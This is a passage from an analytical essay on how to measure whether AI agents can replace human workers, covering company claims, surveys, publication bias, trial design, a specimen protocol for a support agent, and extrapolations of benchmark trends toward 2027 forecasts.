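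The bank blamed the reversal on its own assessment, so the reversal is weak evidence about how well the bot handled the calls it took. It is stronger evidence that a firm can misjudge how much work remains after AI takes some of it. The error became public because the staff had a union that could challenge the figures. Mistakes at other firms may never be reported.

### What a comparison group would add

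The simplest way to judge a company's claim is to compare it with what happened at other companies. S&P Global's report on AI and jobs, by De Lima, Johnston and Malin, covers the S&P Global 1200, an index of large listed firms. Between January 2025 and January 2026, headcount fell at 83% of these firms and rose at only 13%. A company that shrank after adopting AI therefore did what most large companies did, many of them probably for other reasons.

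A company could get a much better answer by introducing the AI in some places before others. Klarna's assistant was available in 23 markets within its first month. If Klarna had chosen half of them at random and started the rest six months later, it could have estimated the effect on costs as

effect = change in markets with AI − change in markets without AI.

If the cost of customer service fell by 15% in markets with the assistant and by 10% in markets without it, only about 5 percentage points of the fall would be due to the AI. This comparison would remove the effect of a company-wide hiring freeze, as long as the freeze affected both groups equally. It would work less well if the same human agents served several markets, since freeing up their time in one would help the others.

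The delay would have cost Klarna half a year of savings in about half its markets, which may be why firms rarely do this. But a company about to end contracts with hundreds of human agents has good reason to find out first how many it still needs.

### Surveys of workers and employers

The three companies all chose to publicise their use of AI, so their reports can't show how common substitution is. *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. Epoch and the polling firm Ipsos asked them, for each of ten common work tasks, whether AI now does all or nearly all of a task that they or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Twenty per cent said yes for at least one task. The most common was analysing data, at 7.1%.

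The 20% is a share of workers, so it doesn't mean AI has taken over 20% of the work. If a team of five stops paying a translator and uses AI instead, all five could truthfully answer yes, though only one person has lost work. The survey also leaves out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

Workers also told Epoch that they used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6% with no changes. When AI did most or all of a task, they reported saving time in 53% of cases, but about one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. These results are more favourable than those of Epoch's October trial, in which Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. However, workers choose which tasks to give to AI, and a minor edit counts as a revision.

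Employers report a small negative effect on jobs so far. De Lima and colleagues subtract the percentage of firms that reduced their workforce because of AI from the percentage that increased it. Worldwide, the balance over the past year was −5 points. Among large firms it was −8, and they forecast −13 for the year ahead. Small firms forecast +3. A firm that cuts one job counts the same as a firm that cuts 4,000, so the balances don't show how many jobs were lost.

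In another S&P Global survey in the same report, only 24% of organisations named cutting headcount as an aim of their AI projects, compared with 64% for making processes more efficient. Only 22% of projects were meant to eventually run without people. Most of these organisations weren't trying to build a substitute for an employee, though greater efficiency can still reduce the number of staff a firm needs.

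Neither survey separates cuts that firms made after measuring an AI's performance from cuts they made hoping it would perform well. Respondents to S&P Global's survey classed only 37% of the past year's AI initiatives as live and delivering value, so large firms that expect to cut jobs may be relying on systems that don't work yet, as Commonwealth Bank perhaps was. A future survey could ask each firm how long the AI had done the work before the cut, and whether the firm later rehired anyone.

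## How selection and reporting distort the record, and how to limit it

Klarna announced its AI assistant's results after one month, but a firm whose AI pilot failed that month had no reason to tell anyone. Published trials are therefore only a selection of those run, and the people who ran them made choices that affected the results. Some of these choices make agents look better than they are and others make them look worse, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

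### Choosing roles and tasks

Researchers tend to test AI in roles with many similar cases and results that are easy to count. In medicine, for example, *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 65 randomised trials of AI. Thirteen tested software that helps doctors spot suspicious growths during an endoscopy, where a camera already supplies the images. AI probably does better at this kind of work than at most jobs, so such trials overstate how well it would do in general. Benchmarks that concentrate on the hardest fields, such as the one by Kan and colleagues, have the opposite effect.

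Within a role, researchers test only the tasks they can package and grade. Suppose they draw 40 tasks at random from a worker's month but can package only 25, because the other 15 depend on conversations or a private system. If the agent succeeds at 20 of the 25, the published score is 80%. But its success rate on all 40 could be anywhere from 50% to 88%, depending on the 15 untested tasks. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since tasks that are hard to package also tend to be hard for agents.

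Some ways of choosing or altering tasks make agents look worse. The Remote Labor Index leans toward visual work, which current agents do poorly. Epoch AI links this lean to the requirement that judges be able to assess each project by looking or listening. Epoch AI also notes that APEX-Agents used AI models to make its tasks harder, which may have made them less like an analyst's ordinary work.

Participants can also filter the tasks. METR (2026) had software developers list their tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The missing tasks were those on which AI would have saved the most time, so METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too low. METR had also cut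 developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them choosier. The experiment tested AI as an assistant, but staff who supply tasks for a job-substitution trial could also distort it by withholding, for example, the work they enjoy.

### Which results become public

Suppose 100 firms try to replace a role with AI and 20 succeed. The public hears about 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures.

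| | All firms | Publicised | Not publicised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Failures | 80 | 8 | 72 |
| Success rate | 20% | 60% | 10% |

The public sees 12 successes and 8 failures, a success rate of 60% when the true rate is 20%. Collecting more cases doesn't correct this. With 10,000 firms there would be 2,000 publicised cases, and 60% of them would still be successes.

Anyone who knew how often successes and failures become public could correct the figure:

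true odds of success = public odds × (share of failures publicised ÷ share of successes publicised)

Here that is (12 ÷ 8) × (0.1 ÷ 0.6), or 0.25, which means one success for every four failures, a true success rate of 20%. The answer depends heavily on the second ratio. The same 20 news stories would imply a true success rate of 33% if successes were three times as likely as failures to become public, instead of six times, and 11% if they were twelve times as likely.

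Researchers can't work out that ratio from the news stories. They need a list of every firm that started a trial, drawn up before anyone knew the results. They could then contact a random sample of the firms that had said nothing. If 2 of 20 such firms had succeeded, the best estimate would be 8 successes among all 80 silent firms, and therefore 20 among all 100 firms. With such a small sample, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 37, but that range is still low enough to reject the 60% figure.

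Medicine has such a list for new drugs, because companies seeking approval must report all their main trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a comparison of the FDA's files with journal articles on 74 antidepressant trials. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of these. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA considered only 51% positive.

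Nobody keeps a similar list of attempts to replace workers with AI, and announcements can give a very different impression from surveys. Employers have blamed AI for 112,713 job cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which questions whether labour data support the claim. But in *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*, Tangermann (2026) reports that more than 90% of executives said AI had had no impact on employment. Both could be true if a few large firms made most of the cuts. Firms also have a reason to blame AI for cuts, since it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Managers' optimism about AI is a poor guide too, since Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports no measurable link between that optimism and productivity.

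Journalists often have the opposite incentive, because an AI that orders eggs for a café without a stove makes a better story than one that orders the right number of napkins. Barmann, who covered the dismissal at Andon Labs' shop for SFist, called the shop a stunt and admitted to amplifying it. If the press reported 10% of the successes in the example and 60% of the failures, readers would see 2 successes and 48 failures, a success rate of 4%. Combining press releases with comic stories doesn't give a balanced picture either, because both leave out trials with unremarkable results.

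### Judges, helpers and human baselines

A vendor that judges its own product benefits if the product passes. Other judges may be biased against AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises several experiments on this bias. In one, 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they were labelled as AI-made. In another, readers preferred news articles labelled as written by people, even when computer-written articles had scored higher for credibility in a blind test.

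AI judges can also mark work down because an AI produced it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI models that review research papers, varying only a statement about AI's role in the work. All of them gave significantly lower ratings when the statement named an AI as the author, but none did when it said that AI had only helped with the writing or code.

Uncounted interventions make an agent look more independent than it is. Presto Automation, which sold a system that took orders at fast-food drive-throughs, told investors that restaurant staff rarely had to step in, citing "non-intervention" rates above 95%. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the SEC, the US financial regulator, explains that this rate left out off-site workers. The first version of Presto's own technology turned speech into text, and people in the Philippines and India then entered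 every order. One executive warned colleagues that "AI is doing NONE of the work". A later version still needed a person for about 70% of orders. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Interventions can also make an agent look worse than it is. In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Presto's new chief executive argued that the company's human helpers stepped in too often. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but a nervous supervisor could easily take over a case the agent was about to finish correctly.

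Weak human baselines make AI look better than it is. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes a claim, based on one person's results, that a program had beaten people at classifying images. Other comparisons didn't report how many people took part or how much their results varied. People recruited online may also be tired or distracted, and they have less to lose from a careless answer than an employee does.

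A baseline can also be much stronger than an ordinary worker. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI designs and interprets experiments, recruited 24 experts for its human baseline and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At least two experts attempted every task, with the same budget as the AI, and the best attempt became the baseline. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the better of two attempts will average about 0.56 standard deviations above the experts' mean. This is a good way to test whether AI can beat strong researchers, but an AI that fell slightly short might still match the person an employer would hire.

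### Late choices and old models

A customer service trial might measure ten outcomes, including satisfaction, speed, refunds and repeat contacts. If the measures are independent and there is no real difference between AI and staff on any of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference. A vendor can then headline that result if it favours the AI, or a critic can if it favours the staff. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, show how much the choice of outcome can matter. Of 25 large heart disease trials whose researchers had to name their main outcome in advance, only 2 found a benefit on it, but 12 found one on some other heart-related measure.

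*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that researchers running AI trials can try different models, prompts and settings until they get the result they want. They may do this without meaning to mislead anyone, for example by revising the prompt whenever the agent does badly and stopping when it does well.

Stopping a trial early exaggerates whatever result prompted the decision. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, simulated a million drug trials and picked out those that would have stopped early because the drug seemed to work. The median trial in that group showed a 55% reduction in risk, while the median true reduction was 39%. A firm that checks its AI pilot every week and declares success after the first excellent week will overestimate the AI in the same way, and a firm that cancels a pilot after one embarrassing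 error may underestimate it.

Testing old models usually makes AI look worse. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for preprints. The main reason seems to be that 62% of randomised trials tested models that developers had stopped updating, rather than that the research was slow. Among studies of models that developers were still updating, randomised trials were no further behind than other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Researchers could therefore avoid much of the delay by choosing a newer model.

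Many papers test models that are already behind the frontier on the day of the test. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited more than 18,000 papers and found that the median paper tested a model about 10 points below the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scores about 8 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is one major version older and one tier lower. Yet about half of the papers' abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a reader could easily take an old or cheap model's failure as evidence about what AI can do now.

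A poor scaffold can also hide what a model can do. Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose after its evaluators used better scaffolds as well as better models. According to Epoch AI, the index's early Linux desktop couldn't run Photoshop, so agents had to use weaker substitutes. APEX-Agents gave models 79 special tools, but many were wrappers around ordinary programming tools that the models could probably have used better directly. Small handicaps can add up. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine settings that each preserve 95% of a model's ability together preserve only 63% of it (0.95⁹), assuming the losses are independent.

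### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Registering a trial means publishing its main outcome measure and planned analysis before it starts. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample of large heart disease trials, 17 of the 30 from before 2000 (57%) reported a benefit on their main outcome, and none of the 30 had been registered in advance. All 25 of the later trials had been, and 2 of them (8%) reported a benefit on their main outcome. Registration may not explain the whole fall, because other things changed too and there may have been fewer effective drugs left to discover. But 12 of the later trials found a benefit on another measure, which researchers could have presented as the main outcome if they hadn't registered a different one. This suggests that registration explains much of the fall.

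Registration is easier to abuse in trials of AI agents than in trials with patients. A researcher could run an agent on all the tasks in an afternoon, then register the trial with the prompt that worked best. To prevent this, somebody outside the team should withhold the tasks until the researchers have registered the model, prompt, number of attempts and scoring rules.

Sampling tasks at random from a work log prevents researchers and staff from choosing tasks that suit them. There is little direct evidence that this improves AI trials, but METR's experience shows how much can go wrong without it. Researchers should include the tasks that nobody can package and note why, so that readers can calculate a range like the 50% to 88% above. They also need to decide whether the sample represents tasks or working hours. If every task has an equal chance of selection, a five-minute email counts as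 much as a two-day report. Sampling tasks in proportion to the hours they took gives a better estimate of how much working time the agent could take over.

Evidence on blind judging comes mainly from medicine. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) combined results from trials that had both blinded and unblinded assessments. Their results imply that if blinded assessors find that a treatment reduces the odds of a bad outcome by 20%, unblinded assessors would typically report a reduction of about 31%. Blinding probably matters most when judges use discretion. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that a lack of blinding exaggerated treatment effects much more for subjective outcomes, but found no overall effect when it combined subjective and objective ones. A firm therefore needs blind judges more for rating an advertising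 design than for counting repaid loans. Medical assessors usually hope that the treatment works, but staff may hope that the AI fails, so the bias in an AI trial could run the other way.

A log of interventions should record how long each one took, as well as how many there were. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases that would each take staff 10 minutes without it, and staff step in on 300 of them. If each intervention takes 3 minutes, the agent saves 91% of the staff's time. If each takes 20 minutes, because staff have to read the whole conversation and calm the customer down, it saves only 40%, even though it still finishes 70% of the cases unaided. To find out whether staff step in too often, researchers could randomly delay some interventions in low-risk cases and see whether the agent recovers.

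In a matched human arm, people do the same tasks as the AI, with the same information and under the same scoring rules. Cowley and colleagues recommend recruiting people with the right level of expertise from outside the research team, testing the task on a few of them first and reporting how much their results vary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's knowledge of chemistry and biology, requires developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited, or to explain why there is no human baseline. These requirements would also suit job-substitution trials.

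The full cost of using an agent includes setting it up, running it, checking its work, fixing its mistakes and compensating customers. The cost of human workers should include recruitment, training and management as well as pay. Researchers also have to report how many cases share the fixed costs. A $100,000 setup adds $10 to the cost of each case if the agent handles 10,000 cases, but only 10 cents if it handles a million.

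Researchers should keep the model version fixed during a trial and report both the version and the test date. Only 20% of the trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed met the requirement to state the version. Results for a fixed version become outdated, so Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials in which researchers can replace the model and compare each new one with the same human results. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) recommends separating what a study measured at the time from what it implies about current systems, and updating only the claims that depend on the newest models.

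The last safeguard is publishing the result whatever it is, which registration alone doesn't guarantee. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined antidepressants that the FDA approved after the older ones described above. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%). That was still a large improvement on the 11% for the older drugs, and it followed new requirements to register trials and report their results.

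Reporting standards turn many of these safeguards into checklists. CONSORT-AI (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*) adds 14 items to the usual checklist for randomised medical trials. Researchers have to report the version of the AI, how they selected its inputs, what people did to help and what errors the AI made. A job-substitution trial also needs to report how much time people spent helping, which CONSORT-AI doesn't require. *Frontier Lag* proposes a 13-item checklist for ordinary tests of AI models, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a written plan and a pilot before the evaluation runs.

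Checklists probably help, but the evidence is weak. The median trial in the review by Martindale and colleagues met 90% of CONSORT-AI's requirements. Trials that reported using CONSORT-AI met 96%, compared with 84% for those that mentioned no guideline, but careful researchers may simply be more likely to use a checklist. A trial can also meet most of the requirements and still omit something important. Readers need the full protocol to check whether the outcome changed, but only 31% of the trials gave access to it. AI developers' reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM and found that the reports included many details inconsistently and left out a few altogether.

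### A specimen protocol for a support agent

This protocol is for an online retailer that wants to know whether an AI agent can do the work of its customer support staff.

| Part of the trial | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| Registration | Publishes the protocol and analysis plan before the AI handles its first case |
| Cases | Includes every new written enquiry about orders, billing and accounts, however incomplete or angry |
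| Assignment | Randomly assigns one customer in three to the AI and two in three to staff, counts only each customer's first case, and tells customers when they are talking to an AI |
| AI | Fixes the model, instructions and tools, and gives the AI the same manuals and account access as staff |
| Human arm | Uses 44 staff with at least three months' experience, on normal pay and with their usual software; other staff take the cases that the AI hands over |
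| Main outcome | Counts a case as a success if the AI or employee who receives it solves it without passing it on and the customer doesn't return with the same problem within seven days |
| Blind judging | Has two outside support specialists check 300 random transcripts for wrong answers, with names and timings removed, and guess which ones are the AI's |
| Interventions | Logs every correction, approval and hand-over in both arms, with the reason and the minutes spent |
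| Costs | Reports the full cost per successful case, including set-up, management, checking and refunds |
| Size and stopping | Stops after 1,100 AI cases and 2,200 human cases, or earlier only if two of the AI's errors each cost a customer more than $500 |
| Publication | Publishes the results within three months, whatever they are |

A hand-over counts as a failure in the main outcome because the trial tests whether the AI can work unaided. Time and cost are also logged, to show whether the AI would still be worth using under supervision. Separate staff take the AI's hand-overs so that the people in the human arm don't get a harder mix of cases. The judges look for errors that a customer might not notice, such as a confident but wrong explanation of a refund rule. They also guess whether the AI or a person handled each case, as a check on the blinding.

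The sample size depends on the smallest difference that matters to the retailer. Suppose staff succeed in 80% of cases and the retailer wants to detect a fall to 75%. The number of cases needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.75. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 1,090 cases, which the protocol rounds up to 1,100. Detecting a fall of only two points would take about 6,500 cases in each arm.

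Some employees are better than others, so 50 cases from one person provide less information than 50 cases from 50 people, and the human arm needs more cases to compensate. If 2% of the variation in success comes from differences between employees, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02, or 1.98. The protocol therefore has 2,200 human cases, 50 from each of the 44 employees. The retailer could skip this adjustment if it cared only about those employees.

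Before the trial, the retailer also decides that the AI passes only if the 95% interval rules out a success rate five points or more below that of staff. With these numbers, the interval extends about 3.3 points either side of the measured difference, so the AI passes only if its measured success rate is less than about 1.7 points below that of staff. An AI that was truly as good as the staff would have slightly more than an 80% chance of passing.

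The trial is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. If the AI makes none in 1,100 cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, which would mean about 27 serious errors a month at a retailer that handles 10,000 cases a month.

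## What the trials imply for forecasts of automation

A retailer that ran this protocol would learn whether today's agent can do its support work, but much less about how many support staff it will employ in 2029. After an agent passes a trial, several things still have to happen before somebody loses a job, and trials measure only some of them.

### From a trial score to a number of jobs

| Link in the chain | What has to be true | What trials contribute |
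|---|---|---|
| Capability on sampled work | Agents can do the tasks somebody chose to test | Nearly every trial measures this |
| Reliability across a role | They do it every time, and can also do the parts nobody sampled | Repeated runs and long posts, of which there are few |
| Cost | Running, checking and repairing the work costs less than a person | Trials that record staff time and spending |
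| Adoption | Employers choose to use agents, and customers and the law accept them | A little, mostly about customers who learn they are talking to a machine |
| Reorganisation | Firms rearrange the remaining work so that fewer people can do it | Only trials that compare whole teams |
| Demand for labour | Cheaper work doesn't attract enough new orders to keep everyone busy | Almost nothing |

An agent's success rate in a trial can be much larger than the resulting fall in human work. Suppose half of an occupation's hours go to work like that in a trial, and an agent succeeds at 41% of it. That rate comes from a real trial, but the other figures here are hypothetical. If the agent costs less than a person for 60% of the work it can do, and 30% of employers use it for that work, it takes over 0.5 × 0.41 × 0.6 × 0.3, or 3.7%, of the occupation's hours. If lower prices then bring in 3% more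 work, the total hours people work fall by less than 1%.

The product can also grow much faster than the success rate. A model that makes fewer mistakes is easier to check and trust, so the other shares tend to rise too. If the success rate doubles to 82%, the usable share rises to 90%, and the share of employers rises to 60%, then the agent takes on 22% of the hours, six times as many as before. Small effects today are therefore poor evidence that later effects will also be small.

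A single constraint, such as cost, can hold back automation even when machines can do many of the tasks. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

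Office agents face a much lower cost barrier. The first agents on the Remote Labor Index cost $2.34 a project, while the professionals charged $633 on average, so the main expense was the failures and the time spent finding them. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the index's measure of cost savings counts a failed project as a saving of 0%, but a client who paid for the attempt and spent an hour reviewing it would have lost money.

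### Extending the index's curve

The best score on the index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, doubling about every three months. Hinchcliffe gives the same doubling time and doubts that anyone can safely project it to 2030. The trend can't last until summer 2027, because two more doublings would take the score to 165%.

A percentage needs a curve that levels off. One simple choice is a straight line in log-odds. If *p* is the success rate, its log-odds are

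L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

*L* is zero at 50% and grows without limit as *p* approaches 100%, so a straight line in *L* gives an S-shaped curve in *p*. The 2025 score has log-odds of −3.66 and the latest score −0.35. Over 12 months, that is a rise of 3.31 ÷ 12, or 0.276 a month. The time needed to reach a target is

months = (L at the target − L now) ÷ monthly rise.

For a target of 90%, *L* is 2.20, so the time is (2.20 + 0.35) ÷ 0.276, or a little over nine months. Counting the interval more exactly gives closer to ten. The index would then reach 90% in August or September 2027 and, on the same line, 99% in spring 2028.

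This method does poorly when tested on past scores. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 4.17% dates from the first half of 2026. If it is treated as a March result, a straight line from October 2025 would have predicted about 9% for November. A line drawn in July, when the best score was 15.8%, would have predicted 31%. An exponential curve drawn in July would have come closer, at 36%, although it makes less sense in the long run. Both methods gave forecasts that were too low, but the next forecast could be too high.

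A straight line also fits any two points perfectly, so the fit can't show how wrong the line might be. The first score came from only six successes. If the true first and latest scores were 5% and 35%, the index would need about 15 months to reach 90%, but if they were 1% and 48%, it would need six months. These figures come from the ends of both sampling intervals, so the true time probably lies well inside that range, but sampling is only one source of error.

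Changed test conditions could matter more. By July, agents had larger budgets, 24 hours for each project and a second agent to criticise their work. If the 2025 agents would have scored 10% under the 2026 conditions, better models alone raised scores much more slowly, and at that rate 90% is 17 months away. Some of last year's gains won't recur, because adding a critic is a one-time change.

The line also assumes that agents will progress as steadily on the remaining projects as they did on the ones they can already do. If 15% of the projects depend on abilities that agents still lacked in July, such as transcribing music, the score can't rise above 85% until agents acquire them. A single new ability can also let agents complete many more projects at once, as better vision may have done for Claude Fable 5.2. If a second professional would match the first on only 80% of projects, an agent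 that scored 90% would already be doing better than a human professional.

The figure of nine or ten months therefore illustrates what happens if one trend line continues. It is still useful, because a forecaster who expects a score of 50% at the end of 2027 has to explain why progress will slow sharply. Even a score of 90% would be little evidence for anything beyond the first link in the chain because, as Epoch AI points out, the projects are so self-contained.

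### Time horizons

A time horizon can keep doubling because it has no upper limit, whereas a percentage stops at 100. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then tested AI models on the same tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster in 2024.

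By February 2026, Epoch was citing horizons of 5.3 and 6.6 hours, whereas extending the seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 would have given about two and a half hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

Half the time is rarely good enough for an employer. In notes on the method's limits, METR (2026) describes fitting a logistic curve with two parameters. For a model with horizon *H* and a task of length *t*, such a curve has the form

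ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H ÷ t),

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a β of 0.6, for example, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only on tasks of about a minute and a half. It would need nearly eight more doublings to do five-hour tasks with 99% reliability. At four months each, that takes about two and a half years.

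This calculation extrapolates the curve beyond what the data can support. METR warns in its notes that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can appear to get worse at the 80% level. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon directly would need many more tasks, most of them very short. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend, which would mean a long but fairly predictable delay between a model's first successes and dependable work.

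The bigger difficulty is the kind of work being tested. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it with an algorithm. Epoch AI objects that horizon tasks leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects with no clear criterion for success. It suggests tracking what fraction of a detailed task list AI has automated, which would at least show the parts of a job that a rising score doesn't cover. Horizons don't work at all on the Remote Labor Index, because longer projects weren't harder for agents.

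METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. METR pays people to design evaluations, so this was a small job-substitution trial. Its result looks much more like those of Epoch's office trials than like the horizon trend.

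### Ho's dates and the next bottleneck

Ho's February 2026 attempt to automate his own job, published by Epoch AI, included a forecast for each of his three tasks. He counted a task as done when AI produced something he would use.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web page for an economic model | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write a publishable article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
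| Publish a finished article on two websites | 10%, very slowly | Mid-2028 |

Ho could extend METR's trend to make a forecast for the web page, which he thought would take a person several days. He expected AI to succeed at day-long software tasks about half the time by the end of 2026. He had no such trend for writing, where he expected slower progress, partly because AI developers have more to gain from automating software engineering. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, with a median pay of $133,000, but only about 350,000 writing jobs, which pay roughly half as much.

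Epoch's later trials covered interactive data tools and short research reports, which resemble Ho's first two tasks. In November, Hong again found no model that met the employee standard. This fits Ho's forecasts but is only weak evidence for them. If his chances were right and the tasks were independent, there was a 77% chance that AI would not manage any of the three by the end of the year. Even if he had given each task a 30% chance of success, three failures would not have been surprising. His date for the publishing task now looks the most likely to be too late, because models have become much better at operating a computer by sight.

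Ho argues that forecasting when a job will end from a list of its tasks gives too early a date, partly because of how probabilities combine. Suppose AI has a 70%, 50% and 60% chance of managing the three tasks by early 2029. Its chance of managing all of them is 21% if they are independent, and at most 50% however closely they are linked. Adding tasks to the list can only lower that chance, and Ho didn't try to list everything he does or choose the tasks hardest to automate.

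Mollick's other reason is that when AI masters a task, it reveals work nobody had thought to list. For example, he asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a demanding literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model researched, designed and built a website that would have taken people months. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and its second attempt at a livelier one was a children's game with bells to ring. The model made each correction in minutes but noticed none of the problems itself, so the scarce skill was recognizing that the site was dull, rather than building it.

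Ho expects to spend more of his time managing several AIs, coping with their odd weaknesses and working on vaguer problems. He expects his job to last "a handful more years" after AI can do large parts of it. His argument is hard to test because somebody can always propose another bottleneck. It would be easier to test if he said how long each one should last. Employers can also cut jobs before the last bottleneck is gone by giving the remaining work to fewer people. A forecast that treats the job as "not yet automated" would miss those cuts.

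### How well forecasters have done

The errors in recent AI forecasts are a reason to distrust predictions that automation is far off. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on other questions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

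Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Models scored 94% by September on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted 32% by the end of the year.

Those forecasts mostly concern capability and sales, which are early steps towards replacing workers. Revenue is some evidence of adoption, since customers have to want the product, but it also grows when a firm buys AI for its whole staff and dismisses nobody. Ho points out that when he wrote in February, GPT-5.2 had already matched professionals on GDPval, but the economic effects remained muted. A forecaster who had predicted that score exactly and assumed that job losses would follow would have been badly wrong.

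Todd's results and Ho's argument are therefore compatible. The sensible response to both is to expect agents to master listed tasks earlier than seems natural, and to allow a longer gap between mastery of the tasks and loss of the job. The length of that gap is mostly guesswork, because nobody has a comparable record of forecasts about it.

### Two forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All the authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

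Their main evidence is an estimate in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that progress at Anthropic is already at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much. At twice the pace, a year's progress takes six months, and the better models that result may speed up research again. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

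Outsiders can't check much of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. In September, METR had also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. METR (2026) called it a substantial advance on verifiable tasks and thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but wasn't certain. Forecasters also have to avoid counting the acceleration twice, because the Remote Labor Index's rise to 41.3% already includes whatever help AI gave its developers over the past year.

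In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to improve quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. They describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

The two forecasts imply different results for role-level trials. If the AI Futures Project is right, an agent should pass a tryout as an AI researcher during 2027. It would join a team for several weeks, choose its own experiments and need no more correction than a strong colleague. Scores on open-ended work such as Epoch's should also catch up with benchmark scores within months. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, benchmark scores will keep rising while agents in ordinary jobs still need help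 with judgement, and the same agent will do much better at firms that have reorganised their work around it.

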